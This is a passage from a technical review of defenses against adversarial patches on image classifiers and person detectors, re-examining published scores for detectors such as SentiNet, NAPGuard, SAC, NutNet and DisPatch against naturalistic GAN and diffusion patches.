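Digital Watermarking, a defense by Jamie Hayes, uses a saliency map to locate the suspected patch and then alters that region before classification. Naseer and colleagues point out that the most salient region of a clean photograph is usually the object, so the defense damages the information the classifier needs. In their tests, accuracy with Digital Watermarking was 52.77% on clean images and 67.70% on images with a LaVAN patch covering about 2% of the area. Accuracy was higher under attack presumably because the patch sat near the border and the defense altered that region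 instead of the object.

Two later defenses deal with this by checking whether a salient region can impose its label on other pictures. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use a method called Grad-CAM to find the region. It combines the feature maps Aᵏ in the last layers of the network into a heat map,

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

where αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to map k, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. SentiNet keeps the area where the heat map exceeds 15% of its maximum, and subtracts areas that also support other likely classes.

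SentiNet then pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the label of the suspect image. A large region could cause mistakes just by covering parts of the image, so SentiNet also pastes in random noise of the same shape and records how confident the classifier remains. An adversarial patch should change many labels, while the noise should leave the classifier's confidence high.

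Jujutsu averages the saliency map over several noisy copies of the image, smooths it, and draws a box covering about 20% of the picture around the peak. It pastes the contents of the box into the least salient part of two other images. If the classifier gives both the same label as the original image, Jujutsu flags a possible attack and uses a GAN to repaint the box in the original. If the label doesn't change after the repainting, Jujutsu removes the flag.

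SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful attacks with the toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of the image, and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. When Chen and colleagues ran it against patches covering 5% to 7% of the image, it detected 73.04%, with false alarms on 7.66%. Jujutsu detected 96.89% and raised false alarms on 1.74%.

Jujutsu's false alarms, unlike those of LGS, depend less on texture than on whether the suspect region contains something the classifier recognizes. A small bird, for example, may fit entirely inside Jujutsu's box and still be recognizable when pasted into another picture. Before the repainting check, Jujutsu flagged about 4% of clean ImageNet images but none of the celebrity faces in another dataset, where the box usually held only part of a face.

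These calculations don't measure how natural a region looks. The closest thing to a test of a natural-looking patch is Chou and colleagues' experiment with a yellow flower. An attacker had tampered with the training of a road-sign model so that it read a stop sign with the flower on it as a warning sign. SentiNet detected 85.0% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 13.1% of clean signs. The flower was not a naturalistic patch in the usual sense, because the attacker had altered the model, not the flower. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that model's coarse heat maps, not to the flower's appearance. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested a patch made with an image generator.

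In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues trained a GAN on 945 photographs of flowers and searched its latent space for flowers that fool classifiers. Single flowers made each of three classifiers give the attacker's chosen label to between 94% and 95% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Random flower pictures, tested on a sample of 1,000 photographs, raised the share with any wrong label only from 21.1% to 30.49%.

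Doan and colleagues report that their patches, called TnTs, evade both certified and empirical defenses. The proofs behind the certified defenses may not have covered patches as large as the TnTs in the main experiments, which took up 10% to 20% of the image. Whether a TnT evades an empirical defense should depend on which statistic the defense uses. SentiNet and Jujutsu test whether a region carries its label into other pictures, which TnTs do well. If Jujutsu's box contained the flower, both test images would take on the attacker's label about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94, from the attack's success rate). A random flower would rarely have this effect, so the test would separate an adversarial flower from a harmless one even if the two looked equally natural. This is a prediction, however, and it assumes that the saliency map finds the flower.

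Chou and colleagues tested whether a patch could work and have low saliency by training patches for both goals at once. At the best balance between the two, about 10% of attempts fooled the classifier and kept the heat map off most of the patch. Chen and colleagues made a similar attempt against Jujutsu, and the average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. These results support the idea that a patch needs to be salient to work, at least when it has to make the classifier give many images the same chosen label. The second result is less certain, because the calculation was so slow that Chen and colleagues trained these patches on 200 images instead of their usual 2,000.

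A gradient-based saliency map can also, in principle, understate a patch's influence. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be almost zero even when the patch as a whole has a large effect. If a classifier turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A patch that makes the classifier very confident could therefore look unimportant on a saliency map of the probability. Grad-CAM avoids this particular problem by using the score before it is converted to a probability.

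A larger problem is that SentiNet and Jujutsu protect classifiers, while most naturalistic patches hide people from object detectors. When the toaster patch fools a classifier, the classifier outputs "toaster", and the defender can look for the pixels that caused that label. After a successful hiding attack, the detector draws no box around the person, so the defender has no prediction to explain and no label to test on another image. The defender could compute saliency for candidate boxes that the detector rejected, but would have to choose which of the many boxes to examine.

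Jujutsu worked poorly even for classifiers when the attacker wanted any wrong label instead of a specific one. Chen and colleagues had to drop the pasting test and rely on repainting alone, and false alarms rose to 44%.

### Internal activations

Zmask and APE avoid the need for a label by looking at activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce at each location of the image. Zmask compares each activation a with its usual values on clean images through a z-score,

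z = (a − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation. It flags connected regions where the scores are high. APE, short for adversarial patch-feature energy, likewise looks for regions whose internal features are unusually strong.

A patch can affect the output only by changing activations, but it does not have to make them larger. A hiding patch might cancel the activations that signal a person, and an ordinary picture of a dog can also produce strong activations. The argument that a working patch must produce large activations is therefore weaker than the corresponding argument for saliency.

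Wu and colleagues tested APE and LGS on photographs with eight kinds of patch. They scored them by patch AP, which is average precision for drawing boxes around patches:

| Patch | Appearance | LGS | APE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | not naturalistic | 2.95 | 2.24 |
| AdvPatch | not naturalistic | 8.33 | 4.27 |
| AdvCloak | not naturalistic | 10.14 | 4.26 |
| AdvTshirt | not naturalistic | 12.85 | 54.70 |
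| AdvTexture | not naturalistic | 13.13 | 31.83 |
| GAN patch | naturalistic | 4.09 | 12.09 |
| Diffusion patch | naturalistic | 6.38 | 9.34 |
| LAP | naturalistic | 4.39 | 7.28 |

(AdvPatch is the patch of Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture comes from TC-EGA, and LAP stands for "legitimate adversarial patches".)

LGS scored very poorly on both naturalistic patches and patches that do not look natural. Wu and colleagues use its scores on naturalistic patches to argue that existing methods cannot handle such patches, but its scores on the other patches ranged from 2.95, its lowest on any patch, to only 13.13. LGS averaged 4.95 on naturalistic patches and 9.48 on the rest, which is consistent with a natural look lowering its scores somewhat but does not show that the natural look caused the failure.

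APE is an even poorer example of a defense that natural looks defeat. It did better on each of the three naturalistic kinds than on T-SEA, AdvPatch or AdvCloak. Its high average on the other patches comes entirely from AdvTshirt and AdvTexture. (Wu and colleagues give 4.95 as the average of both defenses on naturalistic patches, but this is the figure for LGS alone. For APE it is 9.57.)

The scoring method also puts both defenses at a disadvantage. LGS and APE produce masks, which Wu and colleagues converted into boxes to calculate AP. Suppose a mask covers a patch except for two thin gaps that divide it into three equal strips. If each strip becomes a box, its IoU with the patch is about 1/3. All three boxes count as false detections, although painting over the mask would remove nearly the whole patch. Any background texture that the mask picks up may add more false boxes, and Wu and colleagues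 observed many such masks from both defenses.

They also ran LGS with a threshold of 0.17 instead of the original 0.1. At 0.17, LGS would no longer smooth the softly textured block from the example above, where g was 0.14. The higher threshold would also remove some false boxes, so its net effect on the score is unclear.

Tarchoun and colleagues compared LGS's masks with the patches directly and got a very different result. On indoor images with the patch of Thys and colleagues, LGS located 57.25% of patches, whereas its patch AP for the same kind of patch in Wu and colleagues' test was 8.33. The different scoring methods may not explain the whole gap, because the photographs and settings also differ. Still, the gap is large enough that a patch AP of 4 or 6 is weak evidence about how much of a naturalistic patch LGS darkens.

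## Defenses that learn what patches or clean images look like

LGS and Jedi apply hand-written rules, while other defenses get theirs from data. Some learn from photographs with patches in them and others from clean photographs. PAD uses a pretrained segmentation model to look for regions that do not belong in the scene.

The patches a defense misses should depend largely on its training data. A defense trained on patches should miss those unlike its examples, while one trained on clean photographs should miss patches that resemble such photographs. A patch finder trained on clean photographs is therefore the better test of the argument that natural-looking patches evade defenses.

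### Training on example patches

Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to mark the pixels of a patch. It then completes the shape of the marked area and removes that area. SAC also trains the U-Net with a form of adversarial training to make it harder to fool. PatchZero works similarly and sets the pixels it marks to zero.

Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO object detector recognizes, so the same network draws boxes around both people and patches. It needs no separate finder and adds very little running time. According to Zheng and colleagues, its developers alternated between optimizing a patch against the current model and training the model on that patch.

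NAPGuard, by Wu and colleagues, is a separate finder, a YOLOv5 object detector whose only class is "patch". Its basic training, like that of any object detector, chooses the weights θ that minimize E[L(M_θ(x), y)], where M_θ is the finder, x is a photograph with a patch, y is the patch's true location and L is the usual detection loss.

A network trained this way may learn to recognize patches by a garish color, a certain texture or the straight border of a square, and the training does not control which. If all the training patches are garish, color alone may be enough to find them, and the network may then miss a patch that looks like a dog.

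### NAPGuard step by step

Wu and colleagues add two things to the basic finder, one during training and one when it runs. The training addition works on each photograph x as follows:

1. Make a sharpened copy, G(x) = x − ∇²x. The Laplacian ∇²x measures how a pixel differs from its neighbors.
2. Pass the original and the copy through the finder's feature layers F, and penalize the difference with the alignment loss L_p = (1/n) Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(G(xᵢ))‖².
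3. Have the finder locate the patch in both versions. This gives the ordinary detection loss L_d for the original and a second one, L_a, for the copy.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α)L_d + αL_a + βL_p, with α = 0.4 and β = 10.

In a single row of pixels, the Laplacian is the left neighbor plus the right neighbor minus twice the pixel. For a row with brightness 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 that continues at the same levels on both sides, the Laplacian is 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0. Subtracting it from the original gives the sharpened row, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6. The jump in the middle grows from 0.2 to 0.6, and the flat parts further out stay the same.

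The alignment loss would be useless alone, because a network could bring it to zero by giving every photograph identical features. The two detection losses prevent this.

Wu and colleagues reason that naturalistic patches resemble their surroundings in fine detail. Sharpening the whole photograph increases this resemblance, so a patch finder that copes with sharpened photographs should also cope with naturalistic patches. This relies on their disputed view that the harmful part of a patch lies in its high frequencies. The method could also work simply because it trains the finder on altered images, which developers often do to make networks depend less on incidental details. Wu and colleagues' ablation compares training on sharpened copies with training on no altered copies, rather than with another alteration such as random changes of contrast, so a good score does not confirm their theory.

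The second addition blurs part of the photograph before the finder sees it. NAPGuard takes the Fourier transform, keeps the frequencies within a circle whose radius is a quarter of the image width, and transforms back to get a low-frequency image I_low. It selects the pixels where |I_low| exceeds

τ = μ + γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of I_low and γ is 2. It then blurs the selected pixels slightly, with a filter 3 pixels square. The intention is to suppress natural features so that the adversarial ones stand out.

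The formula seems to select bright areas rather than natural features. A low-pass filter returns a softened copy of the photograph, whose value at each pixel is roughly the local brightness. If the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.2, the threshold is 0.85, so NAPGuard would blur only areas close to white and leave a brown dog on a dark shirt unchanged.

The ablation results fit this reading. Training on sharpened copies raised the average patch AP on naturalistic patches from 52.90 to 90.91. Blurring alone added 1.14 points to the basic finder, and combining the two gave 91.00. Wu and colleagues also tested a variant that selects regions by their high frequencies and blurs everything else. It scored 92.76 on the whole test set, compared with 92.24 for the standard version, so it hardly seems to matter which areas NAPGuard blurs.

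### The scores, and whether the comparison is fair

Wu and colleagues trained and tested NAPGuard on their own dataset, GAP, which contains 9,266 images and 25 patches from eight attacks. Fifteen of the patches are naturalistic: nine GAN patches, three diffusion patches and three LAP patches.

The LAP patches are made without a generator. Lin and colleagues explain that the attack uses a measure of color, edges and texture to keep the pattern from becoming too conspicuous. People still do not seem to find the patches natural. In Lin and colleagues' survey, they received 0.01% "natural" votes, even fewer than the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues.

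The table gives patch AP for four defenses and for the "base" finder, the same YOLOv5 model trained on GAP without Wu and colleagues' two additions.

| Patch | Appearance | SAC | PatchZero | Ad-YOLO | Base | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | not naturalistic | 0.00 | 4.08 | 94.79 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
| AdvPatch | not naturalistic | 5.05 | 0.00 | 47.69 | 87.83 | 96.95 |
| AdvCloak | not naturalistic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.29 | 59.94 | 92.24 |
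| AdvTshirt | not naturalistic | 18.97 | 0.00 | 35.89 | 42.07 | 69.53 |
| AdvTexture | not naturalistic | 41.54 | 11.65 | 77.03 | 69.51 | 94.20 |
| GAN patch | naturalistic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.04 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| Diffusion patch | naturalistic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.51 | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| LAP | naturalistic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.74 | 36.23 | 86.07 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the zeros for SAC and PatchZero to the deceptive appearance of naturalistic patches. But SAC also scored 0 on T-SEA and AdvCloak, and PatchZero scored 0 on three of the five kinds of patch that do not look natural. Both defenses also produce masks, so converting these to boxes puts them at the same disadvantage as LGS and APE. SAC scored 20.31 on all the test images together, which is odd given its zeros on five of the eight kinds of patch, unless AdvTexture makes up a large part of the test set.

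The training was unequal too. NAPGuard was trained on GAP, while SAC and PatchZero kept their original training. Wu and colleagues say these two need a label for every pixel, and GAP provides only boxes. Zheng and colleagues later retrained SAC on GAP, so the missing labels can't have been much of an obstacle. After retraining, person AP with SAC rose from 4.17 to 63.19 against AdvCloak, a patch they had kept out of the training.

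Ad-YOLO is a fairer comparison because it trained on the same photographs as NAPGuard, with labels for ordinary objects added. It scored far lower on naturalistic patches than on T-SEA, but its worst result was on AdvCloak. Wu and colleagues suggest that having to learn all the other classes made Ad-YOLO worse at finding patches, which would explain why the base finder beat it on seven of the eight kinds of patch. They highlight an improvement on naturalistic patches of 60.24 points over Ad-YOLO's average. The improvement over the base finder is 38.10 points, which is still large and is a better estimate of what their method contributes.

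None of these scores shows that NAPGuard can find patches from a generator it was not trained on. All nine GAN patches come from one attack and all three diffusion patches come from another, and Wu and colleagues do not report a score for a generator held out of training. Their three "generalization levels" do not measure this either, because they group the test patches by how well the base finder scored on them (94.75, 62.87 and 27.14).

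Sorting the patches this way also makes any new method look better than it is. The hardest level consists of patches on which one particular trained network happened to do badly, so a different network would probably do better on some of them by luck. NAPGuard gained 61.28 points on that level to reach 88.42, above its 84.08 on the middle level, so the patches that were hardest for the base finder were evidently not the hardest for NAPGuard.

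Zheng and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained NAPGuard on GAP with its original settings, then tested it on patches they had made themselves with some of the same attacks. They measured overlap by dividing the number of correctly marked pixels across all images by the number that were marked, part of a patch, or both. NAPGuard scored 77.18 on T-SEA, 35.01 on diffusion patches and only 10.59 on GAN patches. This measure is stricter than patch AP, but the T-SEA score shows that NAPGuard can do well on it. NAPGuard therefore seems to have learned the particular GAN patches in GAP much better than anything common to GAN patches. If so, it may perform poorly even on new patches from a familiar generator.

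### Whether SAC can find a GAN patch

In the appendix to a conference version of their paper, Lin and colleagues write that SAC detected and removed both Thys and colleagues' patch and a GAN patch, and that YOLOv2 then detected the pedestrians again. This seems to contradict the score of 0 in Wu and colleagues' table.

The statement describes a few example photographs, but on average SAC helped only slightly against GAN patches in Lin and colleagues' own test. SAC probably finds an occasional GAN patch but misses most of them. Zheng and colleagues' overlap score for SAC on GAN patches, 0.07, is consistent with this. Wu and colleagues used other patches and counted boxes, so a few successes could easily have had no visible effect on their score.

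The appendix also contains a more useful experiment, which bears on the guess that SAC's training on noise patches was to blame. Lin and colleagues made 1,000 diffusion patches, pasted them at random onto 10,000 photographs, and continued SAC's training on the result. They then tested two versions of their own attack against YOLOv2:

| Version of the diffusion attack | No defense | Original SAC | Retrained SAC |
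|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard version | 11.62 | 11.62 | 29.19 |
| Version with a memory-saving way of computing gradients | 8.56 | 10.14 | 29.91 |

Lin and colleagues correctly stress that their patches still work, since a person AP of 29 is poor when the clean score is 100. But after retraining, SAC did at least as well against diffusion patches as the original SAC did against the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues (24.53), the kind of patch SAC's developers had in mind. Looking natural gave the patches no lasting advantage over SAC, at least when SAC had trained on other patches from the same generator.

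### Learning clean images

A defense trained only on clean photographs cannot overfit to old patches. NutNet, one such defense, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its developers trained the autoencoder to rebuild clean images well and anything else badly. NutNet splits a photograph into blocks and runs each one through the autoencoder. It treats the badly rebuilt blocks as part of a patch and paints them gray.

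Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model in *DIFFender* to detect regions that don't belong in an image. They first tried to remove patches by adding noise to the whole image and having the model remove the noise. The patch survived when they added a little noise, and the rest of the image lost its structure when they added a lot. At a noise level about halfway between, the background came back nearly unchanged, but the patch region came out differently from one attempt to the next.

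DIFFender uses this to find patches. It adds noise up to the halfway level, then makes two single-step predictions of the clean image, one guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and the other by an empty prompt. It averages the difference between the two predictions over three rounds, keeps the areas where the difference is large, and smooths and slightly enlarges them. The same diffusion model then repaints those areas, guided by a second prompt such as "clean". Kang and colleagues tune the prompts on eight images attacked with one kind of patch, rather than relying on exact wording.

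Kang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the patch region is unstable. A patch may be more complex than anything in real photographs, or it may be a meaningful sticker in an inappropriate place. The second reason would also apply to naturalistic patches, since a square picture of a dog on someone's chest is less common in photographs than an ordinary dog.

The RHDE attack takes a realistic sticker and searches for the most damaging place to put it. The attacker chooses the position, not the pixels, so these are not naturalistic patches in the strict sense. DIFFender raised the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy on pictures with these stickers from 39.8% to 53.5%. Against patches made with Brown and colleagues' method, it raised accuracy from 0% to 88.3%. With SAC, accuracy was 84.2% on those patches but only 41.0% on the stickers.

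The stickers were clearly harder for both defenses, though not necessarily because they were harder to find. A well-placed sticker may work partly by covering the feature that identifies the object. If so, the defense has to estimate what was underneath as well as locate the sticker. When Kang and colleagues blacked out the area instead of repainting it, accuracy on the stickers fell from 53.5% to 48.0%.

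Diffusion patches should be especially hard for DIFFender to detect. Lin and colleagues make them by repeatedly adding noise up to the halfway level and removing it with Stable Diffusion, which is close to DIFFender's test. A patch that has been through this process many times should change little in that test. DIFFender might still detect the patch, because the prompt differs and the patch now sits in a street scene instead of filling the picture.

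### Looking for regions that don't belong

PAD looks for patches without training on either patches or clean photographs. It slides a window over the image and makes two maps. One measures semantic independence, or how unrelated a region's content is to its surroundings. The other measures spatial heterogeneity, or how much a region's image properties differ from those of its surroundings. PAD combines the maps, applies a threshold based on the whole picture, and uses Segment Anything, a large pretrained model, to outline the suspicious areas exactly.

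PAD should handle naturalistic patches about as well as others, because a dog print that looks natural is still unrelated to the jacket around it. It would presumably flag a harmless dog print too, and sometimes a person, who may be just as unrelated to the wall behind them. PAD is also far too slow for a live camera, taking about 32 seconds per image in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues' overlap scores allow a rough test of the idea that the training data decides what a defense misses. Scores for different defenses are hard to compare because some mark much more background than others, so the useful comparison is between patches for the same defense:

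- SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which learn from example patches, all did much worse on GAN patches than on T-SEA. SAC fell from 21.22 to 0.07 and Ad-YOLO from 22.39 to 4.61.
- NutNet, DIFFender and PAD, which don't learn mainly from examples of patches, all did better on GAN patches than on T-SEA. NutNet rose from 18.05 to 38.86, DIFFender from 8.40 to 13.80 and PAD from 23.88 to 25.45.

The same pattern was weaker for diffusion patches. All six defenses scored lower on them than on T-SEA, but the first three lost more than half of their score and the other three lost less than a third. DIFFender lost the least, from 8.40 to 7.74, so it did not show the expected weakness. This is weak evidence, though, because DIFFender scored very low on every kind of patch. Zheng and colleagues also had to reimplement parts of it because the published code was incomplete.

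The defenses that model clean images lost the least performance against naturalistic patches. They should have lost the most if these patches got past defenses because they look like clean images. This result agrees with the distance measurements described earlier, in which the GAN patches were further from clean images than T-SEA was.

Defenses that learn from clean images lower detection accuracy even when there is no patch. On clean photographs, Zheng and colleagues measured an average person AP of 92.70 without a defense. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard left it almost unchanged, while PAD lowered it to 91.41, NutNet to 89.41 and DIFFender to 86.55. A defense that flags anything unusual will sometimes flag a harmless object, such as an unusual coat, whereas one that searches for known patches rarely flags anything in an ordinary street scene.

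### Regenerating the whole image

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this drawback by replacing suspicious areas with plausible content instead of a black or gray block. It lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the photograph. A diffusion model redraws the black squares using the white ones as context, then the white squares using the black ones, and DisPatch joins the two results into a completely redrawn image. It then measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the result and sorts the pixels into two groups by amount of change. DisPatch replaces the pixels in the group that changed more with their redrawn versions and keeps the rest of the original photograph.

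DisPatch always makes two groups, so it replaces part of the image even in a clean photograph. This did not lower average precision in Ma and colleagues' tests, which is plausible if the model redraws a brick wall as another brick wall.

DisPatch's checkerboard may make it weaker against naturalistic patches. Half of the patch is always visible while the model redraws the other half. The dog is easier to continue from one square to the next than noise is, because the model has trained on ordinary photographs, including many of dogs. The model may therefore redraw the dog rather faithfully, in which case the pixels change little and DisPatch keeps the original patch.

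Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch and several other defenses on INRIA with GAN patches made by Hu and colleagues' method. The table shows person AP. (DETR is an object detector built on a transformer.)

| Object detector | Patch | No defense | SAC | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv3 | none | 91.0 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 93.4 |
| YOLOv3 | AdvPatch | 49.8 | 57.9 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 90.3 |
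| YOLOv3 | GAN patch | 70.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 96.3 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | 51.0 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 91.4 | 93.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | GAN patch | 71.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| DETR | none | 94.5 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| DETR | AdvPatch | 65.6 | 68.3 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 93.2 |
| DETR | GAN patch | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 |

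Because the GAN patches did less damage, the share of lost AP that each defense restored is a better measure than the raw gain. On YOLOv3, AdvPatch lowered AP by 41.2 points and DisPatch recovered 40.5 of them, or 98%. The GAN patch lowered AP by 20.3 points and DisPatch recovered 13.3, or 66%. The other two detectors show smaller gaps in the same direction. DisPatch works on GAN patches, but not as well as on the unconstrained patch, as expected from the checkerboard argument.

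NutNet did much worse, restoring 75% of the loss from AdvPatch on YOLOv3 but only 19% of the loss from the GAN patch. This seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' overlap scores, in which NutNet marked GAN patches better than AdvPatch. But the two groups made their own patches for different object detectors, and marking a patch doesn't guarantee that the detector will find the person again, since the mask may also cover part of the person. Even so, Ma and colleagues' NutNet result is the best evidence that a natural look can weaken a defense trained on clean images. PAD's results vary too much between detectors, from 75% restored on Faster R-CNN to 13% on DETR, to support a general claim either way.

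Ma and colleagues did not test DisPatch on diffusion patches, which would be a harder test because the attacker and the defender would be using similar models.

### Retraining on more varied patches

Zheng and colleagues tested their own explanation, that a lack of variety in the training data causes the failures, by retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. Their dataset has 94 patches, each pasted into 1,000 photographs, and they used 60% of the images for training. They kept AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks that simulate the bending of cloth, out of the training set. Person AP changed as follows:

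| Patch | In the new training set | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| TC-EGA | yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| AdvPatch | yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| GAN patch | yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| Diffusion patch | yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
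| AdvCloak | no | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

Before retraining, NAPGuard scored between 68.51 and 83.61 on the first five kinds of patch. Its lowest score was on TC-EGA, which does not look natural, and its second lowest was on the diffusion patch. After retraining, it scored between 85.10 and 86.31 on all five, so whether a patch looked natural made almost no difference once NAPGuard had trained on that kind. Together with Lin and colleagues' retraining of SAC, this is strong evidence that finders of this type miss naturalistic patches mainly because the patches are unfamiliar.

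The headline gain of 15.09 points is the average of all 21 changes in the table, but about a fifth of the total comes from one change, SAC's rise of 67.12 points on AdvCloak. The average gain for the two naturalistic kinds is lower, at 8.13 points, partly because there was less to recover.

The experiment also provides little evidence about naturalistic patches that the finder has not seen. Zheng and colleagues used one subject for each generator, a dog for the GAN and a Pomeranian for the diffusion model, with a new version for each of 11 object detectors. The training and test sets work out at 600 and 400 images per patch, so the finders were probably trained and tested on the same patches, placed on different photographs. The two kinds of patch that were new to the finders do not look natural.

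Retraining can make a finder worse. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of patches, person AP fell from 52.21 to 43.85 against AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 against AdvTshirt. They suspect that finders overfit when the training patches are too similar. An operator who retrains on dog patches from one GAN might therefore get a finder that works well only on those patches.

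### Patches from an unseen generator

An attacker can switch to a new image generator in an afternoon, so the operator needs to know how well a finder detects patches from generators missing from its training set. The obvious experiment is to train a finder on unconstrained and GAN patches and test it on diffusion patches, then swap the GAN and diffusion patches and repeat. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues did this.

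In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) ran a similar experiment with ten patches that did not come from image generators. They trained simple classifiers to tell clean photographs from photographs with one of the patches, then tested them on the other nine. The classifiers took their input from one of two pretrained networks, VGG16 or a vision transformer. On photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the best VGG16 classifier for each patch was at least 99% accurate when tested on that same patch. But the vision transformer generalized better to unseen patches, so a developer who chose between the two networks by their scores on familiar patches could pick the worse one for unfamiliar patches.

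Among the finders tested on naturalistic patches, SpaNN's test comes closest to the right experiment. SpaNN flags a whole photograph without locating the patch, so the operator would need another tool to cover the patch. It sums the output of the object detector's first layer into a single map and keeps the values above a threshold. It then groups neighboring values into clusters and records four numbers: how many clusters there are, how far apart the points within them lie, how much that distance varies, and how many values it kept. It repeats this at 20 thresholds, and a small network turns the 80 numbers into an alarm score.

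SpaNN's developers trained its network only on patches made with Thys and colleagues' method. They tested it on a diffusion-generated patch showing a princess, which they chose partly because it is harder to detect than most patches in GAP. The test set combined clean photographs with INRIA photographs in which the patch had made YOLOv2 lose or misplace at least one box. On this set, *SpaNN* reports an accuracy of 90.15% for SpaNN and 65.91% for NAPGuard.

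So a finder can learn from unconstrained patches alone and still recognize a diffusion patch. But the test is small. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/132, which suggests 66 attacked photographs and 66 clean ones. If NAPGuard raised no false alarms, its 65.91% accuracy means it caught 21 of the 66 attacks. That is far below its patch AP of 98.66 on the diffusion patches in GAP, even allowing for the different measure and patch placement.

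SpaNN may generalize better because it uses the detector's response to a region rather than the picture itself. But the detector's first layer responds mostly to edges and colors, which harmless pictures also have. The test included only clean and attacked photographs, so SpaNN might also flag a harmless picture, such as a princess printed on a T-shirt.

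## How much harm an undetected patch does

The third premise of the argument from natural looks is that a patch does its harm whenever a defense fails to find it. Scores for patch finders cannot test this premise because they don't measure whether the object detector still finds the person.

### The benchmark and its leading defenses

Zheng and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how well defenses protect object detectors as well as how well they find patches. For the hiding attacks, they took 1,000 photographs from the INRIA and COCO test sets and pasted a patch onto every labeled person. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, which gave 94,000 images. Eight of the attacks, including the GAN and diffusion attacks, account for 88 of the patches because the team ran each one against all 11 detectors.

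The main results cover the nine empirical defenses but not the two certified ones. Person AP averaged 76.53 with NutNet, 76.12 with PAD, 75.94 with NAPGuard and 71.58 with LGS. The averages for the other five were between 56.23 and 63.12.

NAPGuard's masks matched the patches much better than any other defense's. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but it had the highest average AP and the lowest attack success rate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defense by the AP of the attacked object, not by how accurately it finds patches.

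That advice is sound, but the two defenses had similar average results. NutNet's average AP was only 0.59 points higher, and NAPGuard had the highest average on five of the 11 object detectors, compared with four for NutNet. NutNet's advantage is clearer in the worst case. Its lowest AP for any pairing of attack and object detector was 55.79, compared with 46.93 for NAPGuard.

A patch finder can overlap the patch better than another and still protect the object detector less. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. One finder marks the whole patch plus 4,000 pixels of the wall behind the person, so the whole patch is removed even though the IoU is only 20%. Another marks half the patch and nothing else. Its IoU is 50%, but half the pattern is still there to confuse the detector. The first finder protects the detector better, unless its extra pixels fall on the person. Something similar may have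 happened with TC-EGA, the repeating texture. NAPGuard overlapped slightly better with these patches than NutNet did (49.23 against 43.79), but AP was 68.20 with NAPGuard and 80.16 with NutNet.

### What each defense restores

Zheng and colleagues report that most defenses improve AP only slightly against naturalistic patches. But those patches also do much less damage to begin with, so the defenses have less to restore. A fairer measure is the share of the lost AP that a defense recovers,

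(AP with defense − AP without defense) / (92.70 − AP without defense),

where 92.70 is the average AP on clean photographs. The table gives person AP, with this share in parentheses. The shares are a new calculation from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Patch | Appearance | No defense | SAC | PAD | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
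| T-SEA | not naturalistic | 36.57 | 48.79 (22%) | 73.55 (66%) | 56.30 (35%) | 79.21 (76%) | 47.58 (20%) | 68.03 (56%) |
| TC-EGA | not naturalistic | 44.41 | 58.75 (30%) | 72.78 (59%) | 64.32 (41%) | 68.20 (49%) | 59.98 (32%) | 80.16 (74%) |
| AdvPatch | not naturalistic | 33.89 | 52.37 (31%) | 68.36 (59%) | 57.34 (40%) | 74.36 (69%) | 51.59 (30%) | 72.32 (65%) |
| GAN patch | naturalistic | 73.48 | 73.47 (0%) | 83.15 (50%) | 75.48 (10%) | 81.26 (40%) | 67.51 (−31%) | 80.50 (37%) |
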